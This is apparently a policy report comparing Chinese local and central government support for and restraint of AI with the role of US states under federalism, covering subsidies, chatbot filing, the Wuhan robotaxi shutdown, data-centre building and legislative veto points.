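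Some subsidies come with conditions that serve national policy. Shenzhen Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *深圳市工业和信息化局打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026) has governed several of the city's grants since May 2026. It lets companies use model vouchers only for models that their developers have filed with the national internet regulator, and requires the companies to spend at least 500,000 yuan, half the previous minimum. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, goes further and rewards developers for completing the filing process. Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区工业和信息化产业发展专项资金关于支持人工智能高质量发展若干措施* offers 2 million yuan each to the ten best industry models that pass.

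Shanghai uses advice for the same purpose. Outlook Weekly reports that by April 2026 the city's officials had handled filings for 157 models and given more than 100 companies individual help with compliance. National filing slows AI because a developer has to satisfy the regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The cities cannot remove this requirement, so they help companies meet it faster.

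Shenzhen also pays up to 30% of what a company spends on moving its AI models to Chinese-made technology, to a maximum of 1.5 million yuan. Like Beijing's guidance on chips for data centres, this could slow AI now and speed it up later.

### Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangdong

Other places have much the same priorities. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* found computing vouchers in Beijing, Chengdu and Ningbo, and in Henan and Shandong provinces. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general-purpose AI, covering computing power, data and possible uses. The measures also called for "inclusive and prudent" regulation, a stock phrase for light oversight of new industries, which Shenzhen's regulation also uses.

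Hangzhou Municipal Government's *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025), a draft plan published for consultation, set targets of two world-class foundation models and at least 25 influential industry-specific models by the end of 2025. The city also wanted investment funds worth more than 100 billion yuan to invest in AI. Such a plan directs officials but does not bind companies, and the final version may differ from the draft.

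DeepSeek developed its R1 model in Hangzhou, where neither the Shanghai nor the Shenzhen regulation applied. A city evidently does not need such a regulation to produce a leading AI developer, although Hangzhou may have helped DeepSeek in other ways.

Guangdong had a plan to speed up its AI industry before Shenzhen passed its AI regulation. The official explanation of the regulation, which CSET also translated, lists that plan among the documents the drafters consulted when they defined AI. The drafters were also following national policy, since the central authorities had told Shenzhen in 2020 to take the lead in exploring new fields such as AI and driverless cars.

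### Do any local rules cover catastrophic risk?

Neither 2022 regulation places duties on developers specifically for catastrophic risk. Even if a company in Shanghai or Shenzhen trained a model far above the American threshold, these regulations would not require it to give the city a safety framework, an incident report or an audit. No other Chinese city or province appears to impose such duties either, though there are so many local rules that it would be easy to miss one.

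Shanghai and Shenzhen could each use an existing provision to address catastrophic risk. Shanghai could put the most powerful models on its list of high-risk products and review whether they are "controllable". Companies in Shenzhen already have to assess threats to public security, and the city could require them to submit those assessments. Both cities could begin without a new regulation because they have already given themselves the power to write more detailed rules on risk.

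Shanghai has done more about these dangers through research. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a publicly funded institute, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. It proposes "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory tested leading models against these limits and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none a red one.

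This resembles the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and it proposes specific limits, which SB 53 does not. But it is voluntary. MiniMax, for instance, has no duty under Shanghai's regulation to adopt it or to let the laboratory test its models. The laboratory also has other priorities, including a large programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

The city also subsidises some safety work by companies. Its 2025 measures offer up to 20 million yuan for platforms that provide services such as AI testing and "security governance", and its 2026 manufacturing package offers up to 10 million yuan for systems that protect industrial models and agents. Both categories could include ordinary cybersecurity, so it is hard to tell how much of the money would go towards preventing catastrophes. The city could reach more developers by requiring safety tests for its computing subsidies, much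 as Shenzhen's model vouchers already depend on national filing.

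## What drives and what restrains Chinese local governments on AI?

Chinese local officials have strong reasons to promote AI and few reasons to slow it. Their careers depend on superiors who want growth and new technology, and a successful AI company pays local taxes. The central government imposes most of the restraint. It controls which chatbots can reach the public, limits local subsidies and sometimes freezes permits nationwide. Cities can act against a robotaxi company after an accident, but no province or city is publicly known to have slowed AI against the central government's wishes.

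### The promotion tournament

Economists often describe the careers of Chinese local leaders as a tournament. In this account, the Party compares officials of the same rank and gives the better posts to those whose province or city has the fastest economic growth. Because only relative performance counts, a mayor whose city grows by 6% may win promotion if similar cities grow by 5% but miss it if they grow by 7%.

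The best-known evidence is from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which followed the careers of 254 top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders with better economic records were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. *Incentive or Selection?* found a similar pattern among leaders in 335 cities between 1999 and 2009. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect the Party sending its favourites to places that were already doing well.

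If the tournament thesis is right, AI investment is attractive to officials because a data centre adds to a city's investment figures as soon as construction starts. Safety rules don't improve those figures, and nobody can see when one has prevented an accident. But if an accident blocks the main roads, superiors will ask who allowed it, so officials have more reason to react to accidents than to prevent them.

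### Do connections matter more than growth?

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) challenged the tournament thesis in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. Using a database they built of the careers of Central Committee members, the few hundred people from whom the Party draws its top leaders, they found no evidence that strong growth led to a higher Party rank at any congress since China's market reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and how much revenue a province collected all mattered more.

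Li and Zhou measured whether provincial leaders were promoted or left office, while Shih, Adolph and Liu measured rank within the Party elite. Economic growth might help an official rise from a city to a province, and connections might decide who rises further. Shih and colleagues describe the Party as "simultaneously preoccupied with meritocratic and clientelistic considerations".

At present, both accounts predict that local leaders will promote AI. Under the tournament thesis, they do it because AI might bring growth. If connections matter more, they do it to show loyalty to Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, who wants AI promoted. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI needed support from tax, spending and government purchasing policy, according to a translation by CSET. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media and politics, reports that provincial leaders rushed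 to declare support for Xi's instructions on AI. Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings, and Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, promised a new computing power system.

If Xi decided that AI was moving too fast, local officials' response would depend on which account is right. Officials who wanted to please him would slow down, while those who needed growth would have a reason to delay, and the central government would have to force them. The closest thing to a test so far is Xi's complaint in 2025 that too many provinces were investing in AI.

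### Central careers and local economies

The economist Xu Chenggang calls China's system "regionally decentralized authoritarianism". In a 2011 article, he argued that the central government keeps tight control of politics and appointments but leaves provinces and cities to run most of the economy. Local governments do about 85% of government spending. They also keep part of the main taxes, normally half of value-added tax and 40% of corporate income tax, so if an AI company in Hangzhou pays 100 million yuan in corporate income tax, about 40 million stays in the province.

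This arrangement gives local leaders a lot of freedom in how they pursue a goal, but little in choosing it. They can offer an AI company land, loans and customers without asking the central government, but they cannot campaign on a promise to keep AI out, because their superiors decide their next job.

Sebastian Heilmann, a political scientist, similarly describes how China tries out new policies as "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments test an idea, and the central government decides whether to spread it, change it or drop it. Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) argues that this worked well in sectors where political elites could benefit from new kinds of business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which would have needed public pressure and strict enforcement from above.

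Protection from dangerous AI is much more like a social good than a business opportunity, so Heilmann's argument suggests that cities will experiment much more with robotaxis and computing vouchers than with safety rules. Shanghai and Shenzhen fit this pattern, as they have used their subsidies far more visibly than their powers to review risky products.

### What the central government learns from experiments

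*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) tests how well this system works. It identifies 633 policy experiments, started by 98 central ministries and commissions, in 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020. The average experiment lasted a little over two years, and 53.9% eventually became national policy. Most of the rest faded away without anyone officially cancelling them.

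They found two biases that make policies look better than they are. In 80.7% of the experiments, the places taking part were richer on average than those left out. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested during a trial, especially where leaders had good prospects of promotion. The extra spending stopped once the policy went national.

The central government could in principle correct for all this when it judged the results. To see whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at places that had an unexpected windfall from land sales during a trial. Policies tested in those places were more likely to be adopted nationally, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the quality of the policy. In the 2025 version of the study, they still conclude that the central government is "not fully sophisticated" at interpreting its own experiments.

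None of this is specifically about AI, but AI trials could follow the same pattern. Shenzhen is rich, has good roads and wants its robotaxi trials to succeed. If the central government applies Shenzhen's rules nationwide, a poorer city may get more accidents and fewer benefits than the trials suggested. The national ethics-review pilot may have a similar bias, because officials in places such as Shanghai and Guangdong have more money and expertise than most local officials.

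The study covers only experiments that the central government endorsed. If a city had tried to restrict a new technology and its superiors had quietly told it to stop, the data would not include the attempt.

### How local governments push AI

China's 31 provincial-level governments published new five-year plans in June 2026. All of them name AI as a priority, according to *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026) by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. In August 2025 the central government had clearly instructed every provincial government to help spread AI through the economy, in the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025).

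Many local governments invest in AI companies through their own venture capital funds. Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman compared these funds with private ones in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024). The government funds were spread more widely across the country and backed companies that looked weaker at the time. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen, and private investors often backed companies after the government had. These results suggest that local officials don't simply waste the money. Some of the growth may have come from other official help, though, since a city that owns part of a company has a reason to buy its products.

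Local governments also buy AI to keep order. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched records of protests with government contracts for facial recognition. Local unrest led to more purchases, and the extra purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more products, including for private customers. Superiors also judge officials on whether their cities stay calm, so even a city leader who cared nothing about growth would have a reason to support this kind of AI. The finding may not apply to chatbots, which are less useful to the police and can spread banned opinions.

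Local enthusiasm is most visible in data centres. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, describes Chinese towns and counties competing for projects that many American towns are trying to keep out. In July 2026, Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) data and computing park on a barren island. Jiashan, a little-known county near Shanghai, has opened the first part of a 5 billion yuan centre for training AI models.

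Local governments badly need something to replace property. For years they relied on selling land to developers, but income from those sales fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2024. The economist Sheng Songcheng, a former central bank official, wrote in *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (2026) that many of them now see AI infrastructure as the next property boom. They pay for this infrastructure with subsidies, bonds and money from companies they own.

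Sheng thinks they are mistaken. Property employed tens of millions of people, and buyers of new flats also bought furniture and appliances. A centre with a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen staff. Its chips lose most of their value within a few years, so they are poor security for a loan. Perhaps these arguments have had so little effect because a Party secretary who expects to move on in four years may get the credit for opening the centre and leave the debt to a successor.

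### Xi's question

Xi criticised this rush at a meeting on urban development in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025), he complained that new projects were always in the same few fields, namely AI, computing power and electric cars. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, put the remarks on its front page.

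The following month, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, warned provinces against disorderly competition in AI and told them to build on their own strengths. Even so, all 31 provinces named AI in their plans less than a year later.

A province that kept AI in its plan was not necessarily defying Xi, because the instructions from Beijing were mixed. Xi questioned whether every province should develop an AI industry, and weeks later the State Council told every province to promote the use of AI. A cautious provincial leader could satisfy both by keeping AI in the plan and claiming a speciality, as some did. Trivium China reports that Guizhou, a poor inland province, presents itself as a cheap place for computing, while Inner Mongolia wants to lead in computing that runs on renewable electricity. Xi was objecting to waste and duplication,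 not asking the country as a whole to slow down.

The central government has also tried to stop provinces from outbidding each other for companies. National rules in force since August 2024 generally bar local governments from giving particular companies tax breaks or subsidies unless national law or the State Council allows it. Trivium China concludes that cash handouts are "a thing of the past" and that local governments now compete by offering cheap electricity, places to test products and guaranteed buyers.

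That claim is too strong for AI, because Shanghai and Shenzhen offer vouchers and grants. A voucher open to any qualifying company is probably easier to defend under the rules than a private deal with one company. The limits may therefore have changed the form of local support more than the amount.

### Idle data centres

Nobody knows exactly how much of China's new computing power is unused. Sheng cites an estimate from a research institute at Inspur, a server manufacturer, that AI computing centres use only 30% of their capacity on average. In one western city, a centre built for a thousand chips had filled less than half its racks and used under 30% of its capacity, but cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

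The industry ministry put the utilisation of computing facilities much higher, at 71.4%, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). Its figure covers computing facilities of all kinds, while Inspur's covers AI centres, and the two may define "use" differently. Some of Sheng's examples are also older, and centres that stood idle in 2024 may have customers now because demand for AI grew quickly in 2026. Both figures could also be right if big centres near the main cities are busy and small ones elsewhere are not.

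The central government helped cause the problem. In December 2024 the State Council let local governments use certain bonds as start-up capital for computing projects, and raised the share of these bonds that a province could use as capital from 25% to 30%. Sheng reports that around that time China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Governments and the companies they own to finance projects made up about 35% of the investors.

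Officials have since talked more about coordination. China Net's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an NDRC spokesperson said market forces would play the decisive role in building computing power, with the central government coordinating. The central government prefers computing to be built in eight national hubs and ten clusters, partly to move it to places with spare renewable electricity.

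Stricter limits on data centres may be coming. In July 2026 Trivium China reported rumours that central regulators had circulated new guidance. It would bar local governments from building small data centres, meaning those that cost less than 300 million yuan, with fewer than 1,000 racks and under 2,500 kilowatts of power. Larger ones would need approval in advance, and the very largest could be built only in designated areas under central supervision. A post on Sina Finance in November claimed that several places had tightened approvals for AI data centres, but did not name them.

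Even if the rumours are true, such rules would not necessarily slow Chinese AI. A thousand chips in a remote county are of little use for training a frontier model, which needs tens of thousands working closely together. Stopping the county from buying them would leave more chips and money for the big centres. The country's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, so the central government has hardly restrained its growth.

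### Registering a chatbot

The central government restrains AI companies most regularly by requiring them to register chatbots and similar services. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. A company that uses a model only for its own research or internal work does not have to file.

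The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online censorship. Each province has its own cyberspace office, which handles the first stage. A company in Hangzhou, for example, would go through these steps:

1. The company tests its model against a national standard and prepares a report on its training data, safeguards and results.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office of Zhejiang province, which checks the documents and tests the model itself. The office can send the company back to fix problems.
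3. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC, which makes the final decision.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch it.

A 2024 technical standard for the tests lists 31 risks and requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse but no more than 5% of harmless ones, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

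Most of the 31 risks are about what a chatbot might say, such as content that undermines the state, discriminates, or violates privacy or copyright. None is specifically about a model escaping its developer's control. Still, the review restrains frontier models more than any US state's rules do, because the company has to wait for an official's answer. If a company spends three months fixing its chatbot's political answers, it launches three months later, whatever the rule's purpose.

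Provincial offices have more power over simpler products. If a company builds an app on a model that has already been approved, it only has to register the app with its provincial office. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had approved 302 services, and provincial offices had registered another 105 apps.

A provincial cyberspace office can therefore delay a product, but its motives are mixed. It answers both to the CAC and to the province's own Party committee, which wants local AI companies to succeed. It also has to be careful, because it could share the blame if a chatbot it had recommended insulted the Party's leaders. Helping companies prepare, as Shanghai does, supports local companies and reduces that risk.

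New central rules can make even the biggest companies suspend AI features. In July 2026 Trivium China reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were taking AI agent features offline until they worked out how to comply with rules on AI that imitates a human personality. The rules are meant to prevent psychological harm from products such as AI girlfriends and therapists. Hangzhou's government could not have helped Alibaba much, because it has no power to exempt companies from national rules.

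### The Wuhan robotaxis

Cities have more say over driverless cars. The central government has largely left them to decide how to introduce robotaxis, according to Carscoops, a car news site, so the rules vary widely. Local departments issue the permits. In draft rules for 2026, Xiamen's industry bureau puts itself, the transport bureau and the traffic police in charge of both approving and encouraging driverless cars.

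Wuhan, in central China, became the largest base for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of internet company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of its cars stopped in the middle of the road. Phoenix Tech's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions and one passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt. Phoenix Tech attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, but neither Baidu nor the government had published an explanation by late July.

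Apollo Go stopped taking passengers anywhere in Wuhan the next day. The city's transport bureau opened an investigation and told Baidu to fix the problems, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the city ordered the shutdown, Baidu chose it or someone in the central government insisted on it. If the city ordered it, this is probably the clearest recent case of a Chinese local government stopping a major AI product.

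The central government went further than Wuhan had. On 14 April three ministries told local authorities to inspect their own driverless-car programmes, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). Regulators also stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could keep running the cars they had but could not add more, start new tests or enter new cities. By June officials had drafted a compulsory national standard that would require driverless cars to cope on their own when they lose their connection.

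Shenzhen loosened its driverless-car regulation during the freeze. It passed a major revision on 25 May, which took effect on 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). The revision lowered the barriers for new companies and raised the possibility of opening the whole city to robotaxis, but new companies still had to wait for the central government to let permits resume.

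China resumed issuing robotaxi permits in July, and Momenta, a driverless-car company, got one of the first, for tests in Shenzhen (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). The permit did not let Momenta carry paying passengers without a safety driver. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that other cities had to complete their own safety reviews before approving new tests. A slow or strict city could therefore have kept robotaxis out for longer, but it would have been using a power that the central government had just told it to use.

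By August Apollo Go's cars were taking passengers in Wuhan again, mostly in the suburbs. The shutdown had lasted about four months.

### Has any local government resisted?

Fear of job losses has also slowed robotaxis. In 2024, Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. The Star reports that regulators responded by freezing approvals late that year and did not resume issuing permits until early 2025. The protests worked because they worried the authorities, who care a great deal about unrest. There is no sign that Wuhan's leaders had argued for a freeze against the central government's wishes.

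Local labour authorities have created a smaller obstacle for companies that replace staff with AI. In December 2025 the city of Beijing published a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker whose job it had automated. The ruling may make automation more expensive, but it applied national labour law and does not stop companies from using AI.

Some cities have limited data centres to save energy and land. In 2018 the city of Beijing banned new ones from its central districts and allowed only efficient ones elsewhere. This pushed computing out of the capital, which fitted the central government's aim of moving less essential activities out of the city and its later national programme to send computing work to western provinces.

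In each of these cases, the local authority was carrying out national policy, using a power that the central government had given it, or waiting for a decision from above. No province or city in these cases appears to have slowed AI when the central government wanted it to go ahead. That does not prove it never happens, because an official who disliked a project could lose the paperwork, ask for another study or say that the power grid was full, and journalists would have trouble finding out. But such delays work only until a superior notices, and they would be risky for anyone hoping for promotion.

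Local governments sometimes depart from what the central government wants, and in the known examples this mostly speeds AI up. Provinces kept investing after Xi asked whether they all should, and small cities built computing centres they could not fill.

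## Does federalism give the United States a check that China lacks?

US states have a check on federal AI policy that no Chinese province has, but they have barely used it on the most powerful models. The state laws that apply to every leading developer hardly slow any of them. Some state and local decisions do slow AI, such as refusing a data centre, but they apply only within that state or town.

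The argument that federalism protects Americans from a central government determined to speed up AI has five premises:

1. States can regulate AI without federal consent.
2. Their laws bind developers nationwide.
3. The laws survive federal opposition.
4. The laws restrain AI and do not only document it.
5. Chinese provinces and cities have no equivalent power.

The same power has to meet all of the first four conditions. A strict rule is not much of a check on national policy if developers can avoid it by moving to Nevada, and neither is a nationwide rule that changes nothing.

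### Acting without permission

The classic defence of state experiments is a 1932 Supreme Court dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, reprinted as *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and officials could refuse one where a town already had enough suppliers. Brandeis thought the Court should let Oklahoma try this, because a state in a federal system can "serve as a laboratory" and experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

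Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co v Liebmann* explains that the majority rejected Brandeis's view, sided with an ice seller who had no licence, and barred Oklahoma from enforcing its licensing law. Oklahoma had not needed permission to start its experiment, but a federal court could end it. Courts now defer much more to legislatures on economic policy, so an AI company could not win today just by claiming a right to do business.

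States have used this freedom heavily on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called them "regulators of first resort" on technologies where Congress has been slow to legislate. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois frontier law in the state Senate, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The federal government also cannot order a state to pass a law or run a federal programme, a rule that lawyers call "anti-commandeering".

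The first premise therefore holds. But Brandeis's phrase "without risk to the rest of the country" applies less well to AI than to ice. An ice shortage in Oklahoma affected only that state, while a dangerous model released under one state's lax rules could kill people anywhere, which is a good reason for a federal minimum standard.

### Why one state's rules can spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after the state's car emission limits. When a government with a large, rich market sets a strict standard, companies would rather meet it than lose the customers. Once they have paid to comply, they may want their competitors to pay too. For example, German carmakers that already met American limits supported stricter limits in Europe. Vogel contrasted this with the "Delaware effect", in which governments compete to attract companies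 by offering lenient rules.

The three frontier laws seem to fit the California effect. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty reports, although they have about 20% of the population. The lawmakers had a reason to estimate high, because they wanted to present their law as a national standard, but even half that share would be hard for a developer to give up. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework". It cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the laws' computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

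However, these laws spread easily partly because they only require documents. A company cannot publish a safety framework on the internet for Californians alone, and writing a second one for everyone else would be pointless. A law that delayed a model's release would spread less easily, because a developer could withhold the model in that state and sell it elsewhere. Meta similarly withheld a version of its Llama model from the European Union in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

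Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a week in the United States, and the three states required ten weeks of safety tests before its release there. Delaying the release nationwide would cost the developer $1 billion. Releasing it in the other 47 states first would cost about $400 million, if the 40% estimate is right. Many companies would choose the second option, and most Americans would get the untested model on the original date.

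California could reduce this problem by regulating what developers do in their California offices, including how they train models and use them internally. Companies could move that work elsewhere, although their staff might not want to go. The second premise is therefore true of mild laws but much less certain for strict ones, which would do the most to slow AI.

### The car emissions precedent

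California's power over car exhaust is the best available test of how long a state check can last. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits but let California apply for waivers. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has granted more than 100 waivers, and it must grant one unless it finds certain faults, for example that California does not need the standard.

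Whether California got and kept these waivers depended on who was president. George W. Bush's EPA refused one for limits on greenhouse gases in 2007, and Barack Obama's granted it in 2009. The first Trump administration withdrew another in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. While California's authority was in doubt, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW still negotiated a compromise with the state and agreed to follow it. Cars take years to design, and the companies probably expected California to regain its authority.

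In December 2024 the EPA granted a waiver for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. About a dozen states, including California, had adopted the plan. Five months later Congress voted to cancel this waiver and two for lorries. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn a recent federal agency rule. Congress's audit office and the Senate's adviser on procedure had both concluded that the waivers were not rules covered by the Act. The Senate went ahead anyway, by 51 votes to 44, and Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day.

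The resolutions also barred the EPA from granting substantially similar waivers unless Congress passed a new law. California had used this check for more than half a century, but it depended on a few votes in the Senate.

SB 53 is in a stronger position because California never needed a federal waiver for it that Congress could cancel. Congress would have to pass a law overriding SB 53, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate.

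State AI laws have survived more because of support in both parties than because of Senate procedure. The proposed 2025 moratorium on them was in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, yet senators removed it almost unanimously, less than six weeks after they cancelled the car waivers. The parties were far more divided over cars than over AI. California's car rules had become a Democratic cause, while Republican states such as Tennessee, Utah and Texas had AI laws of their own. Congress may be less likely to override state laws on frontier AI if some Republican states pass them too.

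The car waivers also show the risk of a federal AI law that sets a ceiling and lets California apply for exceptions. The state would need permission to use a power it can now use without permission. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed federal floor could have the same weakness. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. States would keep much of their independence if judges decided, but if the Commerce Department did, a president who wanted faster AI development could have officials rule against California.

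### Can threats do the work of a law?

A state may also weaken a law before anyone overrides it, as Colorado did while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging its AI Act. If legislators drop a clause because they expect a lawsuit, outsiders may never learn why.

This objection is serious, but it does not explain most of what happened to the frontier laws. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, by far the strictest of the bills, in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the White House was not threatening states over AI. The federal threat might have influenced New York's law, because Governor Hochul and legislators removed its release ban in the same month that Trump signed the executive order. But Hochul was also under pressure from industry and had California's milder law to copy.

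Illinois went the other way in July 2026 by adding audits. A month earlier, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The third premise has held so far, but only against a president acting without Congress. Broadband Breakfast points out that none of the main federal attempts of the past year was a statute.

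### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players can explain both why state laws are hard to remove and why national ones are hard to pass. *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players a country has, and the more they disagree, the fewer changes they will all accept.

In a hypothetical example, AI policy is scored from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete halt). Current policy is at 3, the president prefers 2, and Congress prefers 8. Each accepts a new policy only if it is at least as close to their preference as the current one.

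- The president accepts anything from 1 to 3.
- Congress accepts anything from 3 to 10.
- They overlap only at 3, so nothing changes.

The president cannot loosen the rules, and Congress cannot tighten them. If an AI disaster moved the president's preference to 4, the president would accept anything from 3 to 5, and a stricter law would become possible. In China the Party leadership is in effect the only veto player, so it can move policy straight to the number it prefers.

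The real American system has more obstacles than this example. The House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree, and courts can strike down the result. Federalism makes agreement harder because each state has two votes in the Senate, whatever its population. The 21 smallest states have about a ninth of the country's people but 42 senators, one more than it takes to block most bills. Those senators could stop a national AI law if they voted together, though they rarely do.

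Veto players both help and hinder people who want AI to slow down. They make it hard for Congress to override SB 53, but also hard to pass the FRONTIER Act, whose power to suspend a dangerous model goes further than any state frontier law. People who want a slowdown should welcome veto players if they think Washington will mostly push AI forward, but worry about them if they expect an emergency that only the federal government could handle.

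Federalism lets states, as well as Washington, make rules for private companies, and the veto players in Washington make those state rules hard to remove. But states are not veto players in national AI policy. California cannot stop the Pentagon from buying AI or Congress from subsidising chip factories, and it could not protect a developer from a valid federal order to shut down a model.

### Do companies feel any restraint?

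The fourth premise is the weakest for the frontier laws. These laws do not let officials stop a dangerous model, and the Hugging Face attack showed that they do not guarantee officials will hear about every break-in.

One explanation is that states have converged on terms the industry accepts. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and according to Crowell & Moring, on the day it passed the state House unanimously, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match all three states' laws. Since OpenAI could publish a document meant to meet the bill's requirements before the governor had signed it, the bill probably requires few changes from the company.

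*Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025), which directly compares central and local AI policy in the two countries, gives a broader version of this argument. Wu thinks technology companies have become a third regulator alongside central and local governments, and that in both countries they exploit differences between jurisdictions and help write the rules they will have to follow. If Wu is right, the contest between Washington and the states may matter less than it seems, because companies can seek acceptable terms at either level.

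OpenAI's behaviour fits Wu's account fairly well. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety. But Niedermeyer also said that Illinois, California and New York could help set a "de facto national direction", Dougherty reports.

Industry support does not prove that a law is useless, because a careful company may support a rule that it already follows and its rivals don't. Parts of the industry also opposed the Illinois audits, including TechNet, a network of technology executives, which objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A better test of a law is whether the least careful developer has to behave differently. xAI's thin framework suggests that SB 53 does poorly on that test.

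Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the Illinois law but wants more than its compliance audits. He told Dougherty that the next step would be for outside experts to judge when a model is ready for release.

Permits do far more to restrain companies. Texas could pause grid connections for data centres and California could take Waymo off its freeways without the companies' agreement. Permits do not give a state control of the whole country, though, so each type of state power is missing something:

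| State power | Does it bind developers nationwide? | Does it restrain AI? | How Washington could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted frontier laws | Largely | Very little so far | A federal ceiling |
| California's proposed shutdown power | Uncertain | Yes, if the state used it | A federal ceiling or a conflicting federal law |
| Refusing data centres | No | Yes, by limiting new computing power | Building on federal land |
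| Driverless-car permits | No, though Waymo also paused elsewhere | Yes, for one kind of product | A federal law on driverless cars |

Defenders of federalism can argue that even an unused check is valuable. California's legislature could pass the shutdown power in 2027 without asking Congress, and developers know this, which may already make them more careful. But states have only discussed this restraint, so it would be a mistake to credit them for it now.

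### "Federalism, Chinese Style"

The fifth premise seems obvious for a one-party state, but some economists and political scientists have argued that China has a kind of federalism too. The best-known version is from Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1996), in *Federalism, Chinese Style*. They wanted to explain why investors had trusted China's market reforms even though no independent courts protected their property. Their answer was "market-preserving federalism", which has five conditions:

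- Each level of government has its own area of authority.
- Local governments have primary control of their local economies.
- The national government keeps goods, workers and capital moving freely between regions.
- Governments that overspend cannot count on bailouts or unlimited loans.
- The national government cannot take back local powers on its own.

Montinola and colleagues argued that China met these conditions, with important qualifications. If the last condition still held, the fifth premise would be doubtful, because provinces would have powers that Beijing could not simply remove.

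A tax reform in 1994 makes that hard to believe. It raised the central government's share of revenue from about 22% to 56% in a single year. Rich provinces such as Guangdong had enough influence to make Beijing bargain over the terms, but they could not keep the old system. The economic side of the theory is also in dispute. *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (2011) re-examined the usual arguments and found that none convincingly linked decentralisation to China's reforms and growth.

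Even if Chinese federalism had been more secure, it would have done little to slow AI, because its purpose was to protect markets from political interference. Montinola and colleagues explain that jurisdictions compete with each other, so a local government that burdens its companies puts them at a disadvantage against companies elsewhere and may also lose workers and investment.

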